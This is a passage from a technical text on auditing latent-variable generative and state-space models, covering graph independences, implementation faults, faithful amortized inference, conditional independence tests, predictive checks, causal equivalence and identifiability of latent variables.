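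A separation is the strongest result a structural audit can deliver, because it covers all inputs and all future retraining as long as the graph stays the same, whereas a behavioural test covers only the inputs that someone tried. However, the weights must be fixed numbers. Johnson and colleagues give the parameters of their latent model a distribution, which makes the parameters a common cause of every time step, so the independences between steps hold only given the parameters.

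The same procedure can reduce the number of networks an auditor must inspect. Geiger and colleagues give each variable an imaginary parent that stands for its parameters, then check whether this parent is separated from the answer to a question. For the probability of rain in a given season, the wetness network's weights are separated from the answer because every path from them to rain is blocked at wetness, a common effect. If we also condition on the pavement being slippery, the direct path from wetness to rain opens and the weights matter. In a state-space model, every step uses the same transition network, so its imaginary parent has an arrow to every state after the first.

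### What an arrow leaves undecided

An arrow does not guarantee that one variable depends on the other. The wetness network may multiply its rain input by zero, or two influences may cancel. For example, a wet season may bring more rain and less sprinkling in proportions that leave the pavement equally wet all year.

Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, studied models made of probability tables and linear models with Gaussian noise. He proved that in both, the parameter values that create independences not implied by the graph occupy zero volume, so parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of creating such an independence. Meek also cautions that parameter values that nearly create one are the more interesting problem when the evidence is a finite sample.

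This theorem doesn't apply to neural conditionals. Suppose the rain and sprinkler readings both lie between 0 and 1. If every hidden unit of the wetness network has a constant near −1 and weights near 0, each unit's sum is negative for all readings, so ReLU sets it to zero and the network's output doesn't depend on either input. Small changes to these parameters give the same result, so the set of parameter values that produce it has positive volume. Training also differs from a random draw because it can drive a latent variable toward having no effect, as we saw with the ELBO's penalty term.

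### Faults in the implementation

The guarantees hold for a running program only if each network's inputs are exactly its variable's parents in the graph. Several common programming habits break this condition without making the model less accurate.

The simplest fault is an unlisted input. For example, a preprocessing script might subtract each season's average rainfall from the gauge reading before the wetness network receives it. The input is still named `rain`, but the same number now stands for different amounts of water in summer and winter, so season directly influences wetness. A time stamp or a global variable can have the same effect.

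A deterministic side path is harder to spot in a diagram. To save computation, a programmer may summarize the season with a small network and use the summary to predict both rain and wetness. The summary is deterministic, so a diagram of random variables has no node for it, but it lets wetness depend on the season even when rain and sprinkler are fixed. The memory of a recurrent state-space model is a larger example of such a path. Tools that extract a graph from code can detect these paths if their tags are preserved through every step of the computation.

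Adding the memory to the diagram as a node causes the opposite problem, because plain d-separation then misses some true independences. In a recurrent state-space model, two observations are independent given all latent states and actions, yet plain d-separation counts the path between them through the memory as open. Geiger and Pearl describe an extended rule in which the known variables also close a path at any node whose value they determine. The latent states and actions determine the memory, so the extended rule closes this path and shows that the observations are independent.

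Batch statistics link examples that the graph treats as separate. Batch normalization, a common training aid, subtracts the batch's average from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch of two days, the drier day becomes −1 and the wetter day 1, so the network's input shows only which day had more rain. One day's prediction therefore depends on another day's weather. Pyro's tags would not reveal this, because all days in a batch share one variable name. Programs normally switch to fixed averages after training, which removes the link, but someone has to remember to make the switch. Normalizing across the time steps of a sequence is worse, because it passes information from later steps to earlier ones.

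The last problem arises when a node is a large vector. Suppose "wetness" is a list of 100 numbers computed from a photograph of the pavement. If the photograph shows fallen leaves, the season can be revealed through them. Slipperiness is still independent of the season given all 100 numbers, but not necessarily given only the one number an auditor would call wetness.

The auditor can test for the first three faults directly by holding a network's listed parents and the random seed fixed, changing everything else, including the other examples in the batch, and comparing the outputs. Any difference beyond rounding error reveals a fault. Identical outputs don't rule one out, because the test may have missed the values that would expose it, so the auditor still has to read the code.

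### The recognition network has its own graph

All these independences come from the generative factorization, which does not restrict the recognition network's inputs. The deep Kalman smoother, for example, uses present and future observations, so a patient's inferred condition in March may already reflect a test from June. Good results on old records would therefore mislead someone who wants to use the inferred states for early warning.

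The recognition network can also assume independences that the model lacks. Suppose rain and sprinkler are both latent, and we observe a wet pavement in the season described above. The posterior probabilities are 35% for rain and 82% for the sprinkler. A recognition network with a separate output for each could get both figures right, but treating the two as independent implies a 12% chance that neither occurred. The correct figure is 0.7%, because the pavement is rarely wet without a cause.

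Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference*, trace this kind of error to designers who simply reverse the arrows. They call an inference graph faithful if it assumes no independence that the generative graph lacks. An unfaithful graph generally rules out the true posterior, however large the networks are. Their algorithm, NaMI, constructs a faithful graph. Here is how it works on the pavement model when wetness and slipperiness are observed:

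1. Remove the arrowheads and link any two parents that share a child. This adds a link between rain and sprinkler.
2. Choose a latent variable with no latent parents, here season. Its parents in the inference graph are its current neighbours, rain and sprinkler. Link these neighbours if they aren't linked already, then set season aside.
3. Continue with the latent variables whose latent parents are all set aside, and choose the one that needs the fewest new links. Rain receives sprinkler and wetness as parents, and sprinkler then receives wetness.

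The result is

$$q(\text{season, rain, sprinkler}\mid\text{wet, slippery}) = q(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{wet})\,q(\text{rain}\mid\text{sprinkler, wet})\,q(\text{season}\mid\text{rain, sprinkler})$$

Rain now depends on the sprinkler, as it should. Slipperiness no longer appears, because it adds no information about the causes once we know the wetness.

A graph with every possible arrow is also faithful, but unnecessary arrows can make training worse. When Webb and colleagues added 12 or 16 arrows to the algorithm's graph for a tree-shaped model, learning was slower and the final result was worse, even though the total network size was the same. For an ordinary variational autoencoder, the faithful graph does link all the latent variables, since any two of them may be competing explanations of an image. On handwritten digits with 30 latent variables, the faithful version had a better ELBO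 than a version with separate outputs for the latent variables at all ten network sizes they tried.

A faithful graph removes the false independences but not every error. For example, a single bell curve can't represent a posterior with two peaks. Webb and colleagues also warn that if a node is a vector, its distribution in the inference graph must allow dependences among all its elements. The deep Kalman smoother in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models* follows the posterior's arrows through time but outputs a separate variance for each latent dimension, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

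### Latent variables that copy the data

The guarantees have a serious limit when they are conditional on a latent variable, because training decides what that variable contains. Consider a graph with one latent variable *z* and arrows to *n* observed bits. The missing arrows make the bits independent given *z*, which appears to be a strong assumption. But any distribution of *n* bits satisfies

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\,P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

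Let *z* be a copy of the first *n* − 1 bits, with their joint distribution as its prior. The decoder outputs those bits unchanged and draws the last bit from its conditional distribution given *z*. Only the last bit is still random given *z*, so the bits are conditionally independent, as the graph requires. A latent variable with 2ⁿ⁻¹ values can therefore reproduce any distribution of *n* bits.

Montúfar (2010), in *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces*, proved that some distributions over *n* bits need 2ⁿ⁻¹ values of *z*. One example is the uniform distribution over strings with an even number of ones, which for three bits are 000, 011, 101 and 110. The bits are independent given *z*, so if a value of *z* left any bit undecided, that bit could flip by itself and produce a string with an odd number of ones, which must not occur. Each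 value of *z* can therefore produce only one string, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings to produce. Even if the probability of any event may be wrong by up to 0.1, a model of 20 such bits still needs about 367,000 latent values instead of 524,288, by a theorem in Ahmed, Fan and colleagues (2026), *Latent-Kernel Discrete Flow Maps for Few-Step Generation*.

A continuous latent variable can do the same with a single dimension. We can cut the area under its normal curve into 2ⁿ slices, each as large as the probability of one string, and the decoder then outputs the string whose slice contains *z*. A large enough network can approximate this mapping as closely as we like. This is why the graph of an ordinary variational autoencoder excludes almost no distribution of images.

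State-space models have the same weakness. In a deep Markov model, the present state separates the past from the future, but each state can store the entire history, *z*ₜ = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). The transition then keeps the stored bits and adds a new one with probability P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), and the emission outputs the newest bit. This satisfies the graph, because each state depends only on the one before it and each observation only on the present state. By the chain rule, the product of the transition probabilities can equal any distribution of sequences.

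At step *t* there are 2ᵗ possible histories, so 20 binary steps need at most 2²⁰ states, or about a million, at any step. A model that uses the same transition at every step also needs at most 2²⁰ states in total. Its first state contains the whole sequence, each emission outputs the state's first bit, and each transition moves that bit to the end.

The medical model of Krishnan and colleagues assumes that a drug can affect later test results only by changing the patient's condition. This assumption rules out nothing if the latent "condition" includes a list of all past prescriptions.

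### How limited capacity restores content

Limiting how much information the latent variable can hold restricts how much it can copy, so the missing arrows again constrain the observed distribution to some extent. Ahmed and colleagues show that if *n* variables are independent given a discrete latent variable with *M* values, their total correlation is at most (*n* − 1) log₂ *M* bits. Total correlation is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. A model with two latent values and 20 observed bits can therefore have a total correlation of up to 19 bits, which it reaches when one fair coin toss sets all 20 bits to the same value.

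This limit can show that a latent variable is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, the 20-bit strings with an even number of ones have a total correlation of 1 bit, yet they need 524,288 latent values. Ahmed and colleagues trained models with up to 16 values on such strings, and the latent variable captured no information. On data that a small latent variable can represent, it captured steadily more information as the number of values increased.

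A continuous variable has a finite capacity only if noise blurs it. In a state-space model, suppose that each dimension of the new state is a signal with variance *S*, computed from the previous state, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance *N*. The information that gets through is the entropy of the sum minus the entropy of the noise. No distribution with a given variance has more entropy than a Gaussian, so

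$$I \;\le\; \tfrac12\log_2\!\big(2\pi e(S+N)\big) - \tfrac12\log_2\!\big(2\pi e N\big) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{S}{N}\Big)$$

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, this is ½ log₂ 101, or about 3.3 bits per dimension. Ten dimensions with independent noise carry at most about 33 bits.

In a deep Markov model without actions, all the information that past observations share with future ones must pass through this channel. With ten such dimensions, the model cannot generate 100 random bits and then repeat them exactly, whatever its networks compute. The graph now rules that out, but it still allows a state that remembers 20 yes-or-no events, which takes only 20 bits.

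The limit holds for all weights only if training can't change the signal-to-noise ratio. In the deep Markov model, a network sets the noise level, and halving the noise's standard deviation adds almost one bit per dimension. The transition can also enlarge the signal. A designer who wants a guarantee should therefore bound the transition's output and fix the noise. Otherwise the auditor can measure the ratio in the trained model, but the limit then applies only to those weights. A deterministic memory has no noise, so 200 numbers stored at 32 bits each can hold up to 6,400 bits.

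In an ordinary variational autoencoder, this calculation limits how much information the inferred *z* contains about an observation, because the recognition network adds noise. It doesn't limit what the model can generate, because the decoder receives *z* without added noise. The average divergence penalty in the ELBO is an upper bound on the information the inferred *z* contains about the observation. If the inferred means have variance 1 around zero and the added noise always has a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty averages 2.31 in natural-log units, or 3.3 bits, per dimension, which agrees with the channel formula.

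Capacity limits the amount of information a latent variable can hold, but not the kind. A number that identifies each of 5,000 patients takes 12.3 bits, so it would fit into four dimensions at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. Only measurements on the trained model can show whether a state named "condition" contains such a number.

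## Testing the graph against data and interventions

An auditor needs data about the world to test whether the independences in the graph hold for a real pavement or patient, because inspecting the trained model cannot show this.

Data can test an independence directly only if every variable in it was measured. The pavement graph implies that slipperiness is independent of the season given wetness, which can be checked against records of all three. If the rain gauge is broken, that claim can still be tested directly, but the claim that season and wetness are independent given rain and sprinkler cannot. Filling in the rain readings from the recognition network doesn't help, because the network computes them from the other measurements. In a deep Markov model without actions, every independence is conditional on a latent state, so none is directly testable. An auditor can find the directly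 testable claims by using d-separation to list the independences the graph implies and keeping those whose variables were all measured.

### Testing independence among measured variables

Testing is easy if the conditioning variable takes only a few values. Suppose the records list each day as wet or dry. The auditor takes the wet days, compares how often the pavement was slippery in each season, then shuffles the season labels among those days many times. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, slipperiness probably depends on the season even when wetness is fixed. The auditor repeats the procedure for the dry days. If the days are independent of each other, the auditor can limit false alarms to any chosen rate, such as 5%.

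This doesn't work if wetness is a moisture reading with many decimals, because almost every reading occurs only once. The auditor then has to compare days with similar readings and assume that small differences in moisture don't matter. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

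Their theorem concerns tests of whether *X* and *Y* are independent given a continuous variable *Z*. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever continuous distribution the data come from, then it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, for every kind of dependence and every sample size. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

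The proof encodes *X* in the digits of *Z*. It starts with any distribution in which *X* and *Y* are dependent given *Z*. It rounds *X* down to enough digits that the change is negligible, for example to 0.7314, and appends these digits far down the decimal expansion of *Z*, so that 0.52 becomes 0.5200000007314. The new *Z* determines the rounded *X*, so *X* and *Y* are now independent given *Z*. But the data have barely changed, so the test rejects independence about as often as before. These rejections are now false positives, which can occur at most 5% of the time, so the test can't have detected the original dependence more often than that. The full proof also adds noise to keep the distribution continuous and covers tests that are sensitive to tiny changes in the data.

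The theorem doesn't apply if *Z* is discrete, as in the wet-or-dry example. For continuous *Z*, Shah and Peters propose a test called the generalised covariance measure, which relies on accurate prediction:

1. Train one regression to predict *X* from *Z* and another to predict *Y* from *Z*. Either can be a neural network.
2. For each observation, multiply the two prediction errors to get *R*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *f̂*(*z*ᵢ))(*y*ᵢ − *ĝ*(*z*ᵢ)).
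3. Divide the average of these products by its standard error to get *T*.
4. Report dependence if *T* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The test is valid in large samples if the regressions estimate the true averages of *X* and *Y* at each value of *Z* accurately enough. The product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. Suppose *n* is 10,000, the unpredictable parts of *X* and *Y* each have variance 1, and each regression has a mean squared error of 0.01. If the two regressions err in the same places, *T* shifts by up to √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 17%. With a million observations and the same regressions, the shift could reach 10, making a false alarm almost certain. More data can therefore make the test less reliable unless the regressions also improve.

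In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) argue that regression error, rather than hidden digits, explains most failures of popular tests. They studied a kernel-based test, which compares many nonlinear features of *X* and *Y* after removing what *Z* predicts. In one simulation, the same part of *Z* determined both the averages of *X* and *Y* and the dependence the test was looking for. The test raised false alarms in 21% of runs, compared with the 5% that such tests usually allow. The rate was 10% when separate parts of *Z* determined the averages and the dependence.

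Tests can also miss real dependence. In another simulation, the correlation between the two variables was positive for some values of *Z* and negative for others, and averaged zero. The generalised covariance measure can't detect this, because it averages over all values of *Z*. The kernel test can, if its kernel compares observations with similar enough values of *Z*. But when He and colleagues trained the regressions on only 200 observations, some kernel widths produced many false alarms, and choosing the width for maximum sensitivity tended to select those widths. With 1,000 training observations, the false-alarm rate stayed under control.

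A conditional randomization test avoids regression by assuming that the distribution of *X* given *Z* is known. The analyst draws many artificial copies of *X* from this distribution without looking at *Y*, then checks whether the real *X* is more strongly related to *Y* than the copies are (*Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters*, 2025).

| Procedure | Added assumption | Dependence it can miss |
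|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within groups | *Z* takes few values | Any that the chosen comparison doesn't measure |
| Generalised covariance measure | Both regressions are accurate | Positive and negative dependence that cancel out |
| Kernel-based test | Accurate regressions for many features | Dependence at a scale that doesn't suit the kernel |
| Conditional randomization test | The distribution of *X* given *Z* is known | Any that the chosen statistic doesn't measure |

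If a test takes the distribution of *X* from the trained model's neural conditional, a positive result could mean either that the graph lacks an arrow or that the network is inaccurate. Estimated distributions made most tests less reliable in the benchmarks of *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026). All the tests kept false alarms under control when they had the true conditional distributions. With estimates, most of them raised too many false alarms or missed real dependence, although the paper's own method held up fairly well.

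An auditor usually wants to confirm that an arrow is rightly missing from the graph, but a test that finds no dependence is weak evidence for this. A dependence may exist but be too small to detect in the sample, or be of a kind the test can't detect. A report is more informative if it also states how strong a dependence the test would probably have found. To estimate this, an auditor could add an artificial effect of season on slipperiness to the records and increase it until the test reliably detects it.

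### Checks for models with latent variables

When a claim involves latent variables, an auditor can test only its consequences for the observations. In a posterior predictive check, the auditor fits the model, simulates many data sets from it, and compares them with the real data on a chosen statistic. To check for a missing arrow from season to slipperiness, the auditor could use the difference in slipperiness between winter and summer days with similar moisture readings. If only 3 of 1,000 simulated data sets show a difference at least as large as the real one, the model is probably missing something important.

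The standard posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to check it. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, explain that this makes its p-values uncalibrated: when the model is correct, a p-value below 0.05 doesn't occur 5% of the time. Comparing the simulated data with data held back from training solves this under standard conditions. To test the full generative model, the simulations must also start from latent values drawn from the prior. Starting from the latent value inferred for each real observation makes the simulated data too similar to the real data. In Dutta and Moran's simulation studies, this gave uncalibrated p-values even when the model was correct.

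Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, make the comparison among the latent variables. If the data really come from the model, averaging the posterior over all observations gives back the prior:

$$\int p_\theta(z \mid x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx = p(z)$$

The auditor draws one latent value from the posterior for each observation and pools these values. The pooled values should look like draws from the prior, even though the posterior for a single observation can be very different from the prior.

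Seth and colleagues tried this on 50,000 small image patches, using a linear model with 16 latent variables that were independent and normally distributed under the prior. The pooled values were more concentrated around zero than the prior, and the spread of one latent variable changed with the value of another. The second finding contradicts the graph, which has no arrows between the latent variables. A new prior that mixed eight normal distributions of different widths reproduced this pattern by letting the spreads vary together. A formal test still rejected the new prior, perhaps because 800,000 pooled values were enough to detect very small deviations.

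In a state-space model, the latent states depend on each other, so Seth and colleagues check the transition noise instead. In a linear model, they compute *z*ₜ − *Az*ₜ₋₁ from sampled states. These differences should follow the assumed noise distribution, and successive ones should be independent. A correlation between them suggests that the present state is missing past information that affects the next state. For a neural transition, the auditor can subtract the network's predicted mean from each sampled state and divide the result by the predicted standard deviation.

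In a variational autoencoder, the recognition network usually replaces the exact posterior. This makes a failed test harder to interpret, because the problem could be in the prior, the decoder or the recognition network. Passing the test doesn't show that the latent variables are useful, since a recognition network that outputs the prior for every image passes perfectly.

A model can also fail the check when its decoder is good. Dutta and Moran simulated 10-dimensional data from two latent variables that formed two clusters, then fitted a linear model whose prior had only one cluster. Data generated from the prior almost always failed a comparison with held-out data. Data generated from the pooled inferred latent values passed about as often as a correct model would, although the comparison covered only the overall mean. Many recent image generators also replace the prior with a distribution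 fitted to the inferred latent values. An auditor should treat this distribution as part of the model, because it may contain dependences between latent variables that the original graph excludes.

Passing a predictive check can't confirm the graph, because a wrong graph with a flexible latent variable can also reproduce the observations. Even when all variables are measured and the data satisfy every independence the graph implies, some arrows may point the wrong way.

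### Graphs that fit the data equally well

Suppose *X* and *Y* are bits that each equal 1 with probability 0.5 and agree with probability 0.9. One model has an arrow from *X* to *Y*, and another has an arrow from *Y* to *X*. In each model, the cause is a fair coin toss, and the effect equals the cause with probability 0.9.

| | *X* → *Y* | *Y* → *X* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both are 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
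| Probability that *Y* = 1 after we see *X* = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability that *Y* = 1 after we set *X* to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Each of the four combinations of bits has the same probability under both models, so passively collected data cannot distinguish them, however much there is. The models differ only when someone intervenes. Setting *X* to 1 replaces the rule that normally determines *X*. *Y* still copies *X* with probability 0.9 in the first model, but in the second it is drawn without regard to *X* and remains a fair coin toss.

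Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. This is the case when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same common effects of unconnected causes. In the pavement graph, wetness is such a common effect because no arrow connects rain and sprinkler, so the arrows from rain and sprinkler to wetness can't be reversed. The arrow from wetness to slipperiness can't be reversed either, since this would make slipperiness another cause of wetness and create new common effects. But the graph would be equivalent to the original if rain caused the season, which then affected the sprinkler, or if the sprinkler caused the season, which then affected rain. Only background knowledge rules out these two alternatives.

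The same limit applies to arrows between latent variables, even if researchers know which measurements each latent variable affects. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (Zhang, Chen and Moustaki, 2026) proves that in linear models with Gaussian noise, the data can determine such a graph only up to Markov equivalence. In one of the paper's examples, three latent variables have correlations of 0.6 between the first and second, 0.5 between the second and third, and 0.3 between the first and third. Since 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.5, a chain in either direction fits exactly, as does a graph in which the second variable causes the other two. A graph in which the first and third both cause the second doesn't fit, because it would make the first and third uncorrelated.

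### Neural causal models

Neural networks don't remove this ambiguity. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its parents and unobserved noise. In the paper's neural causal models, these functions are neural networks and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1. Two variables that share a noise term have a hidden common cause.

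Xia and colleagues prove in their expressiveness theorem that for any structural causal model with finitely many possible values and no cycles, some neural causal model exactly matches its observations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened to a particular individual under other circumstances). But training won't necessarily find this model. They also prove that for almost every true model, some neural causal model fits the observations perfectly but incorrectly predicts the effects of interventions.

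They illustrate this with an invented study of diet and blood pressure. Four neural models reproduce the observed data exactly, including the 37.5% rate of high blood pressure among people who eat many vegetables. The table shows what each predicts if everyone follows the same diet.

| Model | High blood pressure if all eat few vegetables | If all eat many | Effect of vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
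| Diet affects blood pressure, no hidden cause | 69.6% | 37.5% | Beneficial |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% | 51.6% | None |
| Diet affects blood pressure, hidden common cause, version A | 30.5% | 64.8% | Harmful |
| Diet affects blood pressure, hidden common cause, version B | 30.5% | 21.1% | Beneficial |
| *True model* | *65.6%* | *46.9%* | *Beneficial* |

A correct causal graph rules out some possible answers about the effects of interventions. To build the graph into a model, a designer gives each network only its variable's parents as inputs and lets variables share noise only where the graph shows a hidden common cause. Xia and colleagues prove that models built this way can still represent every effect of interventions in the true system. If the graph and the observed data together determine an effect, any such model that perfectly fits the data predicts that effect correctly,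 even if its networks compute different functions from the real mechanisms. The model predicts every effect correctly if all variables apart from the noise are measured and no two share a hidden cause.

In the diet example, the true graph has an arrow from diet to blood pressure and a hidden common cause. This graph rules out the model with the reversed arrow, but the rate under a vegetable-rich diet could still be anywhere from 21.1% to 64.8%. Xia and colleagues find such ranges by training two copies of a model on the same data, one pushed toward the highest possible effect and the other toward the lowest. If both copies give the same effect, the graph and data determine it. They tested this on eight graphs, four of which determined the effect. For those four, the gap between the copies gradually closed during training, while for the others it quickly grew and stayed large. An auditor could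 use the same procedure to see how much a model's causal predictions depend on arbitrary details of training. The result still depends on the graph being right, including where it assumes no hidden causes.

### Intervening in the model and in the world

An auditor can easily intervene inside a model by replacing one variable's conditional with a fixed value, leaving the other conditionals unchanged and generating data. This shows what the model predicts, which helps to find implausible behaviour but provides no new evidence about the world. Krishnan and colleagues intervened in this way when they simulated withholding drugs from diabetic patients. In the example of the two bits, the models' answers of 0.9 and 0.5 are each consistent, and only setting the real *X* can show which is right.

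In the pavement example, someone could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to run the sprinkler. In a season when it rains on 20% of days, the wetness table given earlier predicts a wet pavement on 92% of days with the sprinkler on and 20% of days with it off. If the pavement is wet on only 70 of 100 sprinkler days, either the graph or the numbers in the model could be wrong. Other predictions depend only on the graph. For example, rain should be equally common whether the sprinkler is on or off, because the graph has no directed path from sprinkler to rain. The auditor can also use a conditional randomization test without estimating the distribution of sprinkler settings, because the coin toss determines it.

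Latent variables are harder to manipulate. An auditor can set a patient's latent "condition" to any value in the model, but a doctor can only prescribe drugs or change something else that may affect it. A prediction about setting a latent variable therefore cannot be clearly tested in the world until someone identifies a real action that changes only that variable.

Biology now provides large data sets with many interventions. In a single-cell CRISPR screen, researchers use gene editing to disturb different genes in different cells, then measure gene activity in each cell. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (Ai and Niu, 2026) explains how even these data can mislead. To identify which gene was disturbed in a cell, researchers detect the guide, the molecule that directs the editing. The experimental batch and how thoroughly the cell was sequenced can affect both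 guide detection and measured gene activity. As a result, even a control guide that targets no gene can appear to have an effect.

Shuffling the guide labels among all cells would break any link between the guides and these technical factors, so it isn't generally a valid test of conditional independence. Ai and Niu show that a modified version can be valid. After each shuffle, their method recomputes the regression for the labels and divides the test statistic by its estimated standard deviation. The false-alarm guarantee is exact if the guide is independent of both gene activity and the technical factors. If the guide is independent of gene activity only once the technical factors are known, the guarantee holds approximately in large samples, provided the regressions are accurate and stable. In simulations and on data from a real screen, the method controlled false alarms much better than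 existing tests when the effective sample size was small.

Other researchers use CRISPR data to learn the graph itself. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) presents GraCE-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a learned causal graph among its latent variables. The model assigns each intervention to a latent variable and changes only that variable's conditional. Training compares the cells the model generates under an intervention with real cells that received that intervention. The recognition network also uses known interactions between genes and proteins, but the decoder doesn't, so these interactions aren't part of the factorization.

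On three CRISPR data sets, using this biological information improved predictions of how cells respond to interventions, including combinations that were absent from training. Predicting an unseen combination can show that the model is wrong, but it tests the graph, the networks and the assignment of interventions together, so success doesn't confirm any particular arrow. The paper presents the learned graphs as plausible biological hypotheses. Its guarantee of recovering the true graph, up to an equivalence class, requires that each latent variable is affected by at least one intervention, that cells under the same intervention are independent samples, and that linear interventional faithfulness holds. This last, technical condition ensures that the effects of interventions remain detectable. If no intervention affects a particular latent variable, the model may still predict well, but the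 data may not determine the full graph.

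## Finding out whether the data determine the latent variables

A model can have the right graph and still contain partly arbitrary latent variables. This happens when a second model, with the same graph but different latent values, gives every possible data set the same probability as the first model does. An auditor can't distinguish the two models with any amount of data, so what they conclude from the latent variables of one may be false of the other.

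### Grades of identifiability

A model is identifiable if different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. Hardly any latent variable model meets this standard, because renumbering the latent variables changes the parameters and leaves the data alone. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, therefore work with a relaxed version:

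$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x)\ \text{for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta \sim \theta'$$

The symbol ~ means that some permitted transformation turns one setting into the other. The wider the range of permitted transformations, the less an auditor can read from the latent variables:

| Permitted difference between two models | What the auditor can still rely on |
|---|---|
| Order of the latent numbers, and the unit, sign and zero point of each | Each latent number separately |
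| Rotation or reflection | Distances and angles, but no individual axis |
| Affine map, *z*′ = *Hz* + *b* with *H* invertible | Straight lines, cluster membership, and how well a linear regression predicts an outside quantity from *z* |
| Any invertible map | Whether two latent states are the same or different |

The pendulum studies in earlier sections used linear regressions to look for velocity in the latent states, and an affine ambiguity wouldn't change their results. None of these grades applies to the weights of a neural network. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so the data can determine at most the function.

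### A rotation that the data cannot reveal

Take an ordinary variational autoencoder with two latent numbers, and suppose that *z*₁ represents the slant of a handwritten digit and *z*₂ its stroke thickness. We can build a second model by rotating the latent space by 45 degrees and undoing the rotation in the decoder *f*:

$$z' = Rz, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad f'(z') = f(R^\top z')$$

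The density of a standard normal distribution depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves, so *z*′ has the same prior as *z*. The new decoder reverses the rotation and then computes what the old one did, so both models generate every image with the same probability. They can also have the same architecture, because *R*ᵀ can be multiplied into the weights of the decoder's first layer. But a digit with slant 2 and thickness 0 now has the latent values (1.41, 1.41), each of which mixes slant with thickness.

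Training on the ELBO can still favor one of the two. Suppose the posterior for some image has variances of 0.01 and 1 and no correlation, which a recognition network with a separate variance for each latent number can represent exactly. After the rotation, the two numbers have a posterior correlation of 0.98. The network can't represent this correlation, and even its best approximation lowers the ELBO for that image by 1.6. This difference comes from the form of the recognition network, and nothing ensures that the favored axes are slant and thickness.

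### Independent sources and nonlinear mixing

The same problem has a longer history in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixed signals. If the mixing is linear and the sources aren't Gaussian, independence is enough to recover them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence isn't enough when the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

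A recipe called the Darmois construction shows that finding independent latent variables is no evidence of having found the causes. Suppose we measure people's height and weight. Let the first latent variable be a person's height percentile, and the second their weight percentile among people of the same height. The second is uniform between 0 and 1 at every height, so the two are independent, and together they determine height and weight exactly. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair with the same properties. Both pairs exist no matter what causes height and weight.

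Stronger assumptions can make the latent variables identifiable. As *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) recounts, Hyvärinen and Pajunen also proved that two sources are identifiable up to rotation if the mixing is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally. Later researchers used an extra observed variable, such as a class label or a time index, and assumed that the sources are independent given its value. A relabelling then has to preserve independence at every value of the extra variable, which is much harder than preserving it once.

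Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the rotation argument to every prior with independent latent numbers. With a uniform prior, for example, one can use percentiles to convert each number to a normally distributed one, rotate, and convert back. Many researchers at the time hoped that modified variational autoencoders would learn "disentangled" latent variables, each tracking one factor such as shape or position. To test whether these methods escaped the problem in practice, the team trained six of them on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds for each of six regularization strengths, producing more than 12,000 models.

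The seed and the regularization strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team also found no reliable way to identify good models without knowing the true factors. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion with over 14,000 models and eight data sets.

In their experiments, stronger regularization generally made sampled latent values less correlated with each other, but for most methods it made the recognition network's means more correlated. Analysts usually read the means, so they can't assume that the independence in the prior holds for the values they read.

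### What survives an affine ambiguity

Suppose the data determine a linear state-space model up to an affine map, and the true transition matrix is *A* = diag(0.9, 0.5). One latent number shrinks by a tenth at each step, the other shrinks by half, and neither affects the other. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees gives

$$RAR^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

An auditor who interprets the off-diagonal entries as influences would conclude that each latent number affects the other, although neither does in the original model. Under an affine ambiguity, the data therefore can't show whether there is an arrow between individual latent numbers.

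The eigenvalues are still 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Both models have one component that halves in about 6.6 steps and another that halves in one step. Any invertible matrix *H* leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, because they are the values of λ that make det(*A* − λ*I*) zero, and det(*HAH*⁻¹ − λ*I*) = det(*A* − λ*I*).

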